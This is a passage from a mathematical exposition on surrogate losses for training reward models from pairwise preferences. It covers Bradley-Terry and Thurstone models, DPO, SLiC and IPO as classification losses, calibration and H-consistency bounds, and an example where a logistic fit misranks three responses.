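A required margin causes the same problem. With the loss ln(1 + e^(−(t − γ))) and γ = 1, the minimising gap for the tides pair is 1.43, which the sigmoid turns into 0.81 instead of 0.7. The gap rises from 0.85 by less than 1 because the margin also raises the loss from the 30% of raters who pick y₂. The 0.7 can still be recovered from the gap, but only by using the formula for the shifted loss.

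Classification calibration guarantees that minimising the loss reveals whether η is above or below 1/2. Another theorem from Reid and Williamson extends this to other thresholds, such as whether more than 80% of raters prefer y₁. Minimising a loss on predicted probabilities reveals which side of the threshold η is on, for every threshold between 0 and 1, exactly when the loss is strictly proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest only at the true probability. The logistic and Savage losses are strictly proper once the sigmoid has turned their gaps into probabilities. Minimising the hinge loss reveals only whether η is above or below 1/2.

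Smoothing the kink in the hinge loss doesn't help much. Reid and Williamson study the family ln(1 + e^(α(1 − t)))/α, which approaches the hinge loss as α grows. (They mistakenly give the limit as α → 0.) The minimising gaps for η = 0.7 and 0.9 are about 1.03 and 1.21 at α = 10, and about 1.003 and 1.02 at α = 100. In principle, η can be recovered at any finite α, but a reward model would have to get its gaps right to the second or third decimal place.

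The Savage loss has the same minimiser as the logistic loss, but their slopes differ. The slope of the logistic conditional risk is p − η, and that of the Savage risk is 2p(1 − p)(p − η), which is close to zero when the gap is large in either direction. If the gap on the tides pair starts at −4, the slopes are −0.68 and −0.02, so training with the Savage loss corrects this mistake much more slowly. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos (2008) introduced the loss in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification* to limit the influence of outliers. The loss is not convex, but this does no harm on a single pair, since Reid and Williamson prove that the conditional risk of such losses falls to a single minimum and then rises. The sum of these risks over many pairs can still have extra local minima.

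### The Bradley-Terry loss from classification

The standard loss for reward models follows from three choices.

1. Treat each comparison as a labelled example, and predict the label from the sign of a gap t.
2. Write the gap as a difference of rewards, t = r(y₁) − r(y₂). The label times the gap is then r_w − r_l, where r_w is the reward of the response the rater preferred and r_l that of the one the rater rejected.
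3. Choose the logistic loss, f(u) = ln(1 + e^(−u)).

Since 1 + e^(−u) is 1/σ(u), where σ is the sigmoid function, the loss on one comparison is

−ln σ(r_w − r_l).

None of the three steps relies on an assumption about how raters choose. Using the hinge loss in step 3 would give max(0, 1 − (r_w − r_l)), which is an equally legitimate classification loss, but its minimiser doesn't encode η.

### The Bradley-Terry loss as maximum likelihood

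The more common derivation starts with a model of how the rater chooses. The Bradley-Terry model (1952) gives each option a positive strength, and the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) writes the strength of a response as e^r, so the probability of picking y₁ is e^(r(y₁))/(e^(r(y₁)) + e^(r(y₂))). Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(r(y₁)) gives σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)).

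Under this model, a rater makes the recorded choice with probability σ(r_w − r_l). If raters choose independently, the probability of the dataset is the product of these terms. Maximising the product is the same as minimising the sum of −ln σ(r_w − r_l), which is the loss derived from classification.

The two routes lead to the same formula but rest on different assumptions. Maximum likelihood assumes that true rewards r* exist and that η = σ(r*(y₁) − r*(y₂)) for every pair. As *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out, a response that more than half of raters prefer then necessarily has the higher true reward. The sign is therefore correct by assumption, and the remaining task is to estimate r*. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the logistic loss recovers r* up to a constant for each prompt, which cancels when the rewards of two responses to the same prompt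 are subtracted.

The Bradley-Terry assumption restricts more than the order of the responses. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. Under the model, log-odds are differences of rewards, so the log-odds of A over B and B over C add up to those of A over C. The odds therefore multiply to 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, which means about 84% of raters must prefer A to C. If only 75% did, the majority order would still be A, B, C, but the model would be false. Wills and colleagues prove that the model holds exactly when the log-odds of every pair are differences of scores.

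This also limits the classification route, because its sign guarantee assumes an unrestricted gap and step 2 restricts the gap. The three logistic minimisers in the 75% example are 0.85, 0.85 and 1.10, but no rewards can produce all three, because the first two gaps would make the third 1.69. Someone who rejects the Bradley-Terry assumption can still use the loss, but can't simply apply the one-pair proof.

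The constraint also changes with the loss, because the function of η that the minimiser encodes must be a difference of rewards. For the squared loss, the minimising gaps are 2η − 1, so these values must add up. If 70% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the gap between A and C is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, which corresponds to 90% preferring A to C. An exponential or Savage loss still gives the 84%, because its minimising gaps are proportional to the log-odds.

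One can also derive the Bradley-Terry model from noise in the rater's judgement. Suppose a rater's impression of each response is its reward plus a random error, and the rater picks the response that makes the better impression. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with scale 1, their difference follows the logistic distribution, so the probability of picking y₁ is the sigmoid of the reward gap.

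The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed a model with normally distributed errors in the 1920s. If the difference of the errors has variance 1, the probability of picking y₁ is Φ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The corresponding loss, called the probit loss, is −ln Φ(r_w − r_l). The gaps that minimise it are 0.52 at η = 0.7 and 1.28 at η = 0.9, a little over half the logistic values. In the example with A, B and C, Thurstone's model predicts that 85% of raters prefer A to C, against 84% for Bradley-Terry, so telling the models apart would take a great many comparisons. The losses differ more on badly misranked pairs, where the probit loss grows with the square of the gap and the logistic loss grows only in proportion to it.

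### Which losses are likelihoods

Suppose that someone wants to run the maximum-likelihood argument for another loss. For f to be a negative log-likelihood, e^(−f(t)) has to be the probability that the rater picks y₁ and e^(−f(−t)) the probability that the rater picks y₂. If raters have to pick one of the two, then at every gap

e^(−f(t)) + e^(−f(−t)) = 1.

Only the logistic and probit losses pass. The logistic loss passes because σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, and the probit loss passes by the same symmetry.

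| Loss | Sum at t = 0 | Sum at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Squared | 0.74 | 1.02 |
| Hinge | 0.74 | 1.14 |
| Savage | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| Sigmoid | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| Logistic with margin γ = 1 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Multiplying a loss by a positive constant a or adding a constant b doesn't move its minimiser, so the requirement could be relaxed to allow both changes, but the hinge loss would still fail it. To make its sum equal 1 at t = 0, we need e^(−b) = e^a/2. The sum at t = 1 is then (e^a + e^(−a))/2, which is greater than 1 for every positive a.

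A loss can fail the test and still encode η. The Savage loss fails badly, but its minimiser is still the log-odds, because squared error is a valid way to score a probability. The test only determines whether minimising the loss counts as maximum likelihood.

Mohri and Zhong need that in one of their theorems. For any convex loss f, they define a "surrogate-induced preference model" in which the probability of preferring one response to another is e^(−f(t)), where t is the reward gap. They argue that if real preferences follow this model, minimising f on comparisons gives the same policy (a language model viewed as a rule for choosing responses) as reinforcement learning with the true rewards. Their definition doesn't require the probabilities of the two possible preferences to sum to 1.

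With the hinge loss and a reward gap of 1, the definition gives the better response a probability of 1 and the worse one a probability of 0.14. In a forced choice the two probabilities must sum to 1, which happens only when the gap is about 0.82 in either direction. The hinge version of the model therefore can't describe forced choices among three responses, because their rewards can't all differ from each other by 0.82. For example, if A is 0.82 above B and B is 0.82 above C, then A is 1.64 above C.

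The missing probability could instead stand for raters who decline to choose. If the true reward gap is 0.5, the hinge model gives the better response a probability of 0.61 and the worse one 0.22, leaving 0.17 for abstentions. Among raters who do choose, 73% pick the better response. But the hinge loss on such comparisons is minimised at a gap of 1, so training would return 1 instead of 0.5, and the policy would also be different. The theorem therefore holds for losses that pass the test, not for convex losses in general. Mohri and Zhong's bounds on ranking error don't use this definition, so the problem doesn't affect them.

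Part of the argument holds for any loss f. Tang and colleagues prove that minimising f directly over policies gives the same result as first finding a reward function that minimises f and then solving the reinforcement-learning problem for that reward. They assume no model of the rater and don't claim that the reward is the true one.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Unchained*, include abstention in their model of choice. The probability of choosing y₁ is an increasing function F of a difference of utilities, with F(t) + F(−t) at most 1, and the remainder is the probability of abstaining. This model covers the logistic loss with a margin γ ≥ 0. With γ = 1, a rater comparing two equally good responses chooses each with probability 0.27 and abstains with probability 0.46. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood, however, would require a dataset that records abstentions and a loss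 with a term for them, which the margin loss lacks.

Zhou and colleagues' main theorem states that for any strictly monotone loss f, convex or not, and any strictly increasing F, there is a strictly proper loss that gives f when combined with F. They conclude that developers can choose the training loss without regard to the model of human choice. But a proper loss has two parts, one for each label, and the theorem matches f to only one of them, while training on comparisons uses f for both. With the logistic loss and Thurstone's F = Φ, for example, the minimising gap on the tides pair is still 0.85, but Φ(0.85) is 0.80, whereas η is 0.7. By Reid and Williamson's uniqueness result, only one function from gaps to probabilities recovers η when f is used for both labels.

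### DPO, SLiC and IPO as classification losses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes its gap from the policy π. Solving the earlier formula for the reinforcement-learning solution for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + c,

where π_ref is the reference model and c depends on the prompt but not on the response. In a difference of two rewards c cancels, which is fortunate because computing it would mean summing over all possible responses. What remains is t = βρ, where

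ρ = ln(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − ln(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)).

Tang and colleagues substitute βρ into the classification losses and recover three published methods. In the table, ρ_w is the value of ρ with the preferred response first, and the last column gives the minimising ρ for the tides pair at β = 0.1.

| Method | Classification loss | Loss on one comparison | Minimising ρ at η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | logistic | ln(1 + e^(−βρ_w)) | 8.5 |
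| SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | hinge | max(0, 1 − βρ_w) | 10 |
| IPO (identity preference optimisation) | squared | (βρ_w − 1)² | 4 |

*On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) lists the same three pairings. Tang and colleagues knew of no existing counterpart for the exponential, truncated squared and Savage losses, so they treated the methods based on these losses as new. They also leave out a supervised term in the original SLiC, so the hinge result describes only SLiC's comparison part.

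*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the original form of the IPO loss as (ρ_w − 1/(2τ))², where τ is the strength of regularisation. Multiplying by (2τ)² doesn't change the minimiser and gives (2τρ_w − 1)², so IPO is the squared loss with β = 2τ.

A positive ρ shows only that the policy favours y₁ over y₂ more than the reference model does. If the reference model is e⁶ times less likely to generate the preferred response than the rejected one, and 1/(2τ) is 5, a policy with zero IPO loss gets the sign right but is still e times less likely to generate the preferred response.

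### Why logistic gaps diverge on unanimous pairs

When every rater picks y₁ (η = 1), the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so Wills and colleagues give the minimiser as +∞ when η = 1 and −∞ when η = 0. The minimisers of the exponential and Savage losses also diverge. At η = 1, the squared loss is smallest at a gap of 1, and the hinge loss is zero for every gap of 1 or more.

The gap diverges slowly because the slope of the logistic loss at gap t is −1/(1 + e^t), which is never zero but soon becomes tiny. If gradient descent updated the gap directly, starting from zero with a step size of 1, the gap would be about 4.6 after 100 steps and 9.2 after 10,000.

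An infinite gap is in one sense the right answer, since it corresponds to a probability of 1, which is the true η. But in DPO it undoes the regularisation, because the minimising ρ is the log-odds divided by β, which is infinite for any β. According to *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), the rejected response then ends up with no probability relative to the preferred one, however heavy the penalty for leaving the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed IPO for this reason in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), they argued that DPO overfits when preferences are deterministic or nearly so. IPO replaces the log-odds, which have no upper limit, with the preference probability, which can't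 exceed 1, so its minimising ρ is never more than 1/β.

Tang and colleagues repeat an experiment from the IPO paper with six losses. The reference model assigns equal probability to three responses, and the dataset has three comparisons, in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₁ beats y₃. With β = 1, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses all lead to a policy that always writes y₁. With the hinge, squared and truncated squared losses, the policy stays closer to the reference. For the squared loss, a hand calculation gives minimising scores spaced 2/3 apart and a probability of 56% for y₁.

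Tang and colleagues expect the diverging losses to behave reasonably in practice because real preferences are almost never deterministic. That is plausible for a population of raters, but a training set may have only one label per pair. If the tides pair has one label, the data show no disagreement, even though 30% of raters would disagree with that label. A model flexible enough to treat every pair separately could lower the logistic training loss by widening all its gaps without limit, including those on pairs where the label came from the minority. The gap settles near 0.85 only if the model has to give similar pairs similar gaps, so that conflicting labels on different pairs balance each other, or if training stops early enough.

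## Proofs that bound the ranking error by the surrogate loss

Early stopping keeps the logistic gaps finite, but it also ends training before the loss reaches its minimum, so Fisher consistency alone gives no guarantee about the ranking error. *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2019) treats stopping short of the minimum as the normal case.

Suppose raters split 57 to 43 in favour of y₁ on every pair. The expected logistic loss is lowest at a gap of 0.28. A model that gives every pair a gap of 0.57 and one that gives every pair a gap of −0.002 both have an expected loss 0.010 above the minimum, but the first agrees with raters 57% of the time and the second 43%. A developer needs a limit on how much accuracy a model can have lost, given how far its loss is above the minimum.

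### Calibration functions

Lost accuracy here means the excess 0-1 risk. A wrong sign on one pair loses θ = |2η − 1|, which is 0.4 for the tides pair.

The two risks that define classification calibration already put a price on such a mistake: their difference, which is 0.082 for the logistic loss on the tides pair. Bartlett and colleagues turn this difference into a function of θ, usually known as the calibration function and written ψ(θ). For a convex calibrated loss the cheapest wrong answer is a tie, so ψ(θ) is f(0) minus the minimum conditional risk at η = (1 + θ)/2. (For other losses they take the largest convex function that never exceeds the difference.)

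With the hinge loss, for example, f(0) is 1 and the minimum risk is 2(1 − η) = 1 − θ, so ψ(θ) = θ. Bartlett and colleagues also work out ψ for the squared and exponential losses. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) lists ψ for the logistic loss in base-2 logarithms, which the table converts to natural logarithms.

| Loss | ψ(θ) | ψ(0.4), the tides pair | Most accuracy lost at excess 0.01 | At excess 0.001 |
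|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 0.4 | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| Squared | θ² | 0.16 | 10 points | 3.2 points |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.083 | 14 points | 4.5 points |
| Logistic | ½[(1 + θ) ln(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)] | 0.082 | 14 points | 4.5 points |

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues is that, for any predictor and any population of pairs,

ψ(lost accuracy) ≤ excess surrogate risk.

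A population's lost accuracy is the average over pairs of a number that equals θ when the pair has the wrong sign and 0 otherwise. Since ψ is convex, ψ of this average is at most the average of ψ over the pairs. Pairs with the right sign contribute ψ(0) = 0, and on every other pair ψ(θ) is at most the pair's excess risk, by the definition of ψ. So ψ of the lost accuracy is at most the population's excess risk.

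The most accuracy the model can have lost is the θ at which ψ(θ) equals the excess risk. The last two columns of the table show this calculation.

Doubling a loss doubles its calibration function, so an excess of 0.01 means different things for different losses. The columns therefore don't show that the hinge loss is 14 times better than the logistic loss. They also don't show how hard it is to reduce the excess to 0.01. Rescaling a loss doesn't change the shape of its calibration function near zero, which determines how quickly the bound shrinks with the excess. Cutting the excess by a factor of 100 cuts the hinge bound by a factor of 100 but the other three by a factor of only about 10.

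The square root in the logistic bound comes from nearly even pairs. At η = 0.55, a reward gap of 0.2 minimises the expected logistic loss, and a tie raises that loss by only 0.005. A gap of 1 minimises the expected hinge loss, and a tie raises it by 0.1. The hinge loss has the better guarantee because its minimiser jumps to ±1 however close η is to 1/2, but this jump also prevents its gaps from encoding η.

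Bartlett and colleagues prove that the bound is tight. For any θ, there is a population and a predictor whose ranking error is exactly θ above the minimum, while its excess surrogate risk is arbitrarily close to ψ(θ). For example, when the population is split 57 to 43, a model with a gap of −0.002 has a ranking error 14 points above the minimum and an excess surrogate risk of only 0.01. No better bound is possible without further knowledge of the raters.

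The bound improves if no pair is closer than 70 to 30. Each wrong sign then adds at least 0.082 to the logistic risk and, because ψ(θ)/θ never falls as θ grows, the excess risk is at least 0.082/0.4 times the lost accuracy. An excess of 0.01 now allows at most 4.9 points of lost accuracy instead of 14, and 0.001 allows about half a point. Bartlett and colleagues prove a graded version, in which the bound on lost accuracy moves from a square root of the excess risk towards a linear function of it as close pairs become rarer.

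### The logistic bound from Pinsker's inequality

The logistic calibration function is awkward to invert. Wills and colleagues prove a simpler bound that gives up almost nothing when the excess is small:

lost accuracy ≤ √2 × √(excess logistic risk).

They present it as a standard result applied to preference data. The proof has three steps for one pair and a fourth for the population.

1. Turn the gap t into a predicted probability q = σ(t). The conditional logistic risk is then −η ln q − (1 − η) ln(1 − q), and its minimum is at q = η. Subtracting the minimum leaves η ln(η/q) + (1 − η) ln((1 − η)/(1 − q)). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the prediction q is from the truth η.
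2. Pinsker's inequality, a general fact about this divergence, limits the distance between the two probabilities: |η − q| is at most the square root of half the divergence.
3. If the sign is wrong, q and η lie on opposite sides of 1/2, so |η − q| is at least |η − 1/2|. The lost accuracy, |2η − 1|, is therefore at most 2|η − q|. A tie loses half as much, and a right sign loses nothing.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together bound the accuracy lost on one pair by √(2 × excess). Averaging over pairs keeps the inequality, because an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality).

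On the tides pair, a gap of −0.5 gives q = 0.378. The lost accuracy is 0.4, twice the distance between q and η is 0.645, and √(2 × 0.213) is 0.653. Most of the slack is in step 3, and that part disappears as the wrong-signed gap approaches zero.

An excess of 0.01 therefore allows accuracy to fall by up to √0.02, or about 14 percentage points, and an excess of 0.001 allows up to about 4.5. To guarantee a loss of no more than one point, the excess must be no more than 0.00005. At an excess of 0.5 or more, the bound is at least 1 and places no restriction on the loss of accuracy.

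The bound is also hard to apply in practice, because the excess is the model's expected loss minus the lowest possible expected loss, which depends on how much raters disagree. Suppose a reward model has a loss of 0.60 on new comparisons. If raters split about 71 to 29 on every pair, the model is already at the minimum and the excess is about zero. If raters are unanimous, the excess is the whole 0.60 and the bound is too loose to be useful. We cannot distinguish these cases from one label per pair, so the inequality relates accuracy to loss but doesn't certify a particular model.

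### Measuring against the best model in the class

Both bounds measure the excess from the best of all predictors, including those that no network of the chosen size can represent. If the best reward model of that size has an excess surrogate loss of 0.2, its Pinsker bound is 63 points, and more training can't reduce it. It would be more useful to know that a model with close to the lowest surrogate loss in its class also has close to the highest accuracy in that class.

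Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, introduced guarantees of this kind. H stands for the class of models. An H-consistency bound has the form

error rate − best error rate in H ≤ Γ(surrogate risk − best surrogate risk in H),

where Γ is a non-decreasing function and the inequality holds for every model in H and every distribution of comparisons. A useful Γ is near zero when its argument is. The full version adds a correction to each side, because one model has to serve all pairs and may be unable to do its best on each of them. With only one pair the corrections are zero.

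The first results for ranking were negative. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Pairwise Misranking Loss Surrogates*, showed that no meaningful bound exists for linear models or neural networks of the usual constrained kinds. Mohri and Zhong extended the result to language-model alignment in April 2026. Their Theorem 4.3 makes three assumptions about the model class.

- For every positive ε, however small, there is a pair of different responses on which every model in the class has a gap smaller than ε. Mohri and Zhong call this equicontinuity, and note that their definition is weaker than the usual one.
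- For every pair and either label, some model in the class predicts that label.
- The class contains the zero function, which gives every response a score of 0.

Γ must therefore be at least 1 everywhere. An error rate can't exceed 1, so such a bound holds for every model, trained or not.

### The proof on one squeezed pair

Suppose the whole distribution is on a single pair and every rater prefers y₂. By the first assumption, we can choose the pair so that no model in the class has a gap larger than, say, 0.01 in either direction. By the second assumption, some model in the class has a negative gap on this pair. That model ranks the pair correctly, so the best error rate in the class is 0.

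The zero function gives the two responses the same score. Mohri and Zhong count a gap of zero as a prediction of y₁, so the zero function's error rate here is 1. Its logistic loss is ln 2, or 0.693. The best model in the class has only a slightly lower loss, at least 0.688, because its gap towards y₂ is at most 0.01.

| Model | Gap towards y₂ | Logistic loss | Excess over all predictors | Excess over the class | Error rate |
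|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the class | 0.01 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero function | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Best model with its sign reversed | −0.01 | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.010 | 1 |

So Γ(0.005) must be at least 1. Squeezing the pair harder replaces 0.005 with a number as close to zero as we like. If Γ is continuous at zero, then Γ(0) is also at least 1, and because Γ never decreases, it is at least 1 everywhere.

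The tie rule contributes to this result. If ties get half credit, the zero function has an error rate of 1/2, and the same argument gives only Γ ≥ 1/2. *Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) obtains this weaker lower bound for a related ranking problem with half credit for ties. But the tie rule isn't essential. If the class contains the sign-reversed version of each of its models, as the class of norm-limited linear models does, the last row of the table gives an error rate of 1 without any tie. That model's logistic excess equals the size of the gap, so it also shrinks to zero.

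It is less clear whether real reward models meet the first assumption. Mao and colleagues show that linear models do if the norm of their weights is at most some limit W, because two inputs a small distance d apart then get scores that differ by at most W × d. The same reasoning covers networks that share a limit on how fast their outputs can change. Mohri and Zhong argue that language models qualify because they are continuous functions, but continuity alone isn't enough. Each model in a class can be continuous while the class as a whole has no common limit. If the class allows scores to be multiplied by any constant, the gap between the scores of any two inputs that one model tells apart can be made as large as we like.

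Applying the theorem literally to text also raises a problem, because a finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many pairs. The second assumption gives each pair some achievable gap above zero, so there is a smallest achievable gap, and the first assumption fails for any ε below it. The example still matters if that smallest gap is tiny. If it is 0.01, no bound can give any assurance about models that are 0.005 or more above the best in the class.

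How much harm this does depends on how common squeezed pairs are. The theorem allows any distribution, including one made up entirely of such pairs, but if they are 1% of the comparisons, they can add at most one percentage point to the error rate. Raters may be nearly indifferent between two almost identical responses, in which case a wrong sign does little harm. It does more harm when raters agree on which response is better despite the small difference, such as a missing "not" or one wrong digit in a sum.

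### Why the two results are compatible

Wills and colleagues prove that a low logistic risk guarantees high accuracy, while Mohri and Zhong write that minimising the loss does not guarantee it. Both theorems are correct because they use different baselines for the excess loss.

On the squeezed pair, the best of all predictors has an unlimited gap and a loss of zero. The zero function's excess is therefore 0.693, and the Pinsker bound on its lost accuracy is √(2 ln 2), about 1.18. This bound is true but uninformative, since lost accuracy can't exceed 1. The exact calibration function gives 1, so the extra 0.18 comes from Pinsker's simplification. The bound for the best model in the class is 1.17, although that model loses no accuracy. Neither the bound nor the excess over the class, which is 0.005 for the zero function and 0 for the best model, can separate the two.

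A developer can therefore rely on the classical guarantee only where the loss is low compared with the disagreement among raters. It isn't enough for the loss to be near the lowest the architecture allows, because the squeezed pair shows that such a model can still rank responses inaccurately.

Mao and colleagues respond by letting the model abstain, for a fixed penalty, when two inputs are closer than some distance d. For linear models with weight limit W and the hinge loss, Γ is then the excess divided by the smaller of W × d and 1. With W = 1 and d = 0.1, an excess of 0.01 gives a bound of 10 percentage points. In their test on ranking CIFAR-10 images, a network trained with the exponential loss misranked 8.33% of pairs without abstaining, far below the 100% that the worst case permits. The best abstention setting lowered the total penalty only to 8.25%.

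### Consistency on finite data

Mohri and Zhong also prove that, under certain assumptions, driving the ordinary logistic loss to zero drives the ranking error to zero. They assume that the distribution contains finitely many comparisons, that the labels contain no noise or contradictions, that some model orders every pair correctly, and that the scores can be scaled up without limit.

Their proof multiplies the scores of a correct model by an ever larger constant, which makes every score gap arbitrarily large. A direct count gives the same result. If there are n equally common comparisons, each tied or misranked one adds at least (ln 2)/n to the average loss, so every sign must be right once the average falls below that amount. For 10,000 comparisons, the threshold is about 0.00007.

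The theorem doesn't contradict the negative result, because no class satisfies the assumptions of both. Unlimited scaling rules out a squeezed pair. Assuming noise-free labels is a strong requirement, because if even 1% of the comparisons were split 70 to 30, the expected loss could never fall below 0.006. The guarantee covers only the comparisons in the finite set, so it extends to new prompts only if the set already includes them.

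### Shifting the loss by a margin

Mohri and Zhong first avoid small gaps by considering only classes in which every model separates the scores of every pair by at least γ. For the logistic loss, the error rate then exceeds the best in the class by at most the excess loss divided by γ, ignoring the corrections. With γ = 1, an excess loss of 0.01 means an error rate at most one percentage point above the best. But they point out that hardly any useful class meets this condition. If a continuous model prefers y₁ for one prompt and y₂ for another, and prompts can vary continuously, the gap must be zero for some prompt in between.

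So they move the margin from the model into the loss, which becomes the familiar f(t − γ). Their Theorem 6.2 bounds the error rate above the best in the class by

(excess shifted loss over the class)/f(−γ) + A,

again with corrections. They call A the margin approximation gap. It is the average over pairs of the best shifted loss that the class can reach on each, divided by f(−γ), minus the corresponding average of the best error rates.

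Whenever a pair is tied or misranked, the shifted loss is at least f(−γ), so the error rate is at most the average shifted loss divided by f(−γ). The theorem reduces to this inequality when written out in full, because the best-in-class losses in the two terms and the corrections cancel. Lin objected to this kind of upper-bound argument in 2001. The argument also works without a margin (γ = 0), where the error rate is at most the average logistic loss divided by ln 2. This bound can be useful when raters almost always agree. For example, an average loss of 0.1 on new comparisons means an error rate of at most about 14%, and the calculation doesn't require knowing η.

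Adding a margin does not make the bound informative for the squeezed pair. Take γ = 1 and the same limit of 0.01 on the gaps. The zero function's shifted loss is f(−1) = 1.313 and the best model's is f(−0.99) = 1.306, so the approximation gap A is 1.306/1.313, or 0.994. The theorem bounds the best model's error rate by 0.994 and the zero function's by 1, while the true rates are 0 and 1. For any fixed γ, A tends to 1 as the limit on the gaps shrinks to 0.

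The proof of Theorem 4.3 also applies to the shifted loss. It requires only that the loss be continuous and never increase with the gap, and shifting preserves both properties. With the margin, the loss for a tie on this pair is 0.007 above the best in the class, up from 0.005. No margin could raise this difference beyond 0.01, because the slope of the logistic loss is never steeper than 1.

Disagreement among raters weakens the bound further. On the tides pair with γ = 1, even an unrestricted predictor can't get the average shifted loss below 1.105. Dividing this by 1.313 and subtracting the unavoidable error rate of 0.3 gives an approximation gap of 0.54. At the exact minimiser, Theorem 6.2 therefore only limits the lost accuracy to 54 percentage points, although the one-pair proof guarantees that the minimiser has the right sign.

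### Which losses tolerate a margin the model can't reach

Mohri and Zhong use the approximation gap to compare losses. If the largest gap a class can produce is K and the required margin γ is larger than K, the normalised loss on a unanimous pair can't fall below f(K − γ)/f(−γ), a ratio they call the margin-capacity profile. For the polynomial hinge loss max(0, 1 − t)^k, the ratio is (1 − K/(1 + γ))^k, which shrinks as k grows. For the logistic loss, it is roughly 1 − K/γ when K and γ are both large. They conclude that the cubic hinge ranks strictly ahead of the squared losses, which rank strictly ahead of the logistic.

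The hierarchy depends on the raters being unanimous. The table gives the lowest upper bound that each shifted loss can provide on the error rate when K = 1 and γ = 2.

| Shifted loss | Unanimous raters (lowest possible error rate 0) | Raters split 70 to 30 (lowest possible error rate 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Logistic | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Squared hinge | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Cubic hinge | 0.30 | 0.88 |

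With a 70–30 split, the cubic hinge drops from first to last because its steep tail also magnifies the loss from the 30% who pick the other response. The four bounds in that column differ little, and none is informative. The table compares only upper bounds on the error, and the minimising gap has the right sign in every case shown.

Mohri and Zhong emphasise that a fixed margin also pushes a model to separate responses that mean the same thing. They therefore propose a margin proportional to the distance between the two responses, measured for example by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). This is sensible for near-synonyms, but it removes the margin in the case where they identified the problem. If the two responses in the squeezed pair are nearly identical, their margin is nearly zero and the loss is almost the ordinary logistic loss. Their theorem also divides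 each comparison's loss by a factor that depends on its margin, but their proposed training objective does not.

### Whether a margin is necessary

Mohri and Zhong state in their abstract and conclusion that a margin is necessary for consistency. Their proofs support this for only one meaning of "margin", the gap between the scores a model gives to a pair. As the squeezed pair shows, a class of models must be able to produce distinct scores for a pair before a small excess loss over the best in the class can guarantee the right order. This requirement applies to the models, and changing the loss doesn't alter which gaps they can produce.

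It doesn't follow that the loss itself must require a margin γ. Mohri and Zhong's finite-data theorem proves consistency for the logistic loss with γ = 0, and the calibration results of Bartlett and colleagues hold without a margin for unrestricted predictors. For the exponential loss a margin can't matter, since e^(−(t − γ)) is e^(−t) multiplied by the constant e^γ, and Mohri and Zhong prove that their bound doesn't depend on γ. A margin may still help a real network trained for a limited time, and they report experiments in which it did.

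## Proofs for many pairs scored by one reward function

The one-pair theorem lets each pair have its own gap, but a reward model computes every gap from one score per response. Ten responses to a prompt form 45 pairs, but the 45 gaps depend on only nine free numbers, since adding a constant to all ten scores changes no gap. The one-pair proof relied on the fact that minimising the average loss also minimises the conditional risk on each pair, which is no longer guaranteed when pairs share scores.

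Tang and colleagues only conjectured that some of the sign result carries over to reward models. In general, the sign result doesn't carry over, even with unlimited data and a model that can give any response any score. This problem differs from the squeezed pair of Mohri and Zhong, where the models were too limited.

### Three responses in the wrong order

Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, and raters compare the three pairs equally often. A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time. Any scores with A > B > C give all three pairs the correct sign. Minimising the logistic loss gives scores of about 1.22 for A, 1.51 for B and 0 for C, which wrongly ranks B above A.

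| Pair | Preference probability | Best gap for this pair alone | Gap from the fitted scores | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 0.41 | −0.29 | 43% |
| A over C | 60% | 0.41 | 1.22 | 77% |
| B over C | 99% | 4.60 | 1.51 | 82% |

The fitted model ranks B above A. It agrees with raters 66% of the time (the average of 40%, 60% and 99%). The correct order would agree 73% of the time.

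More training can't fix this, because the loss is convex in the three scores and these scores are its only minimum, up to an added constant. Their average loss is 0.565, while any scores that put A level with or above B have a loss of at least 0.569. Gradient descent on the scores would therefore end with B scored highest even if it started from the correct order.

The three best gaps in the table are incompatible. Fitting the A–B and B–C pairs exactly would put A 5.0 above C and predict that A wins 99% of the time. A actually loses 40% of its comparisons with C, and each of these would have a surrogate loss of about 5. The rewards that minimize the total loss shrink the B–C gap to about a third of its best value and put A below B.

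### Win totals and the Borda count

The logistic fit follows a simple rule. On one pair, the slope of the conditional risk is the predicted probability minus the true one. Raising A's score moves both of A's gaps, so at the minimum the errors in A's two predicted win probabilities must cancel. The same holds for B and C. Each response's predicted win total therefore equals its actual win total:

- A: 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 in the data, 0.43 + 0.77 in the model.
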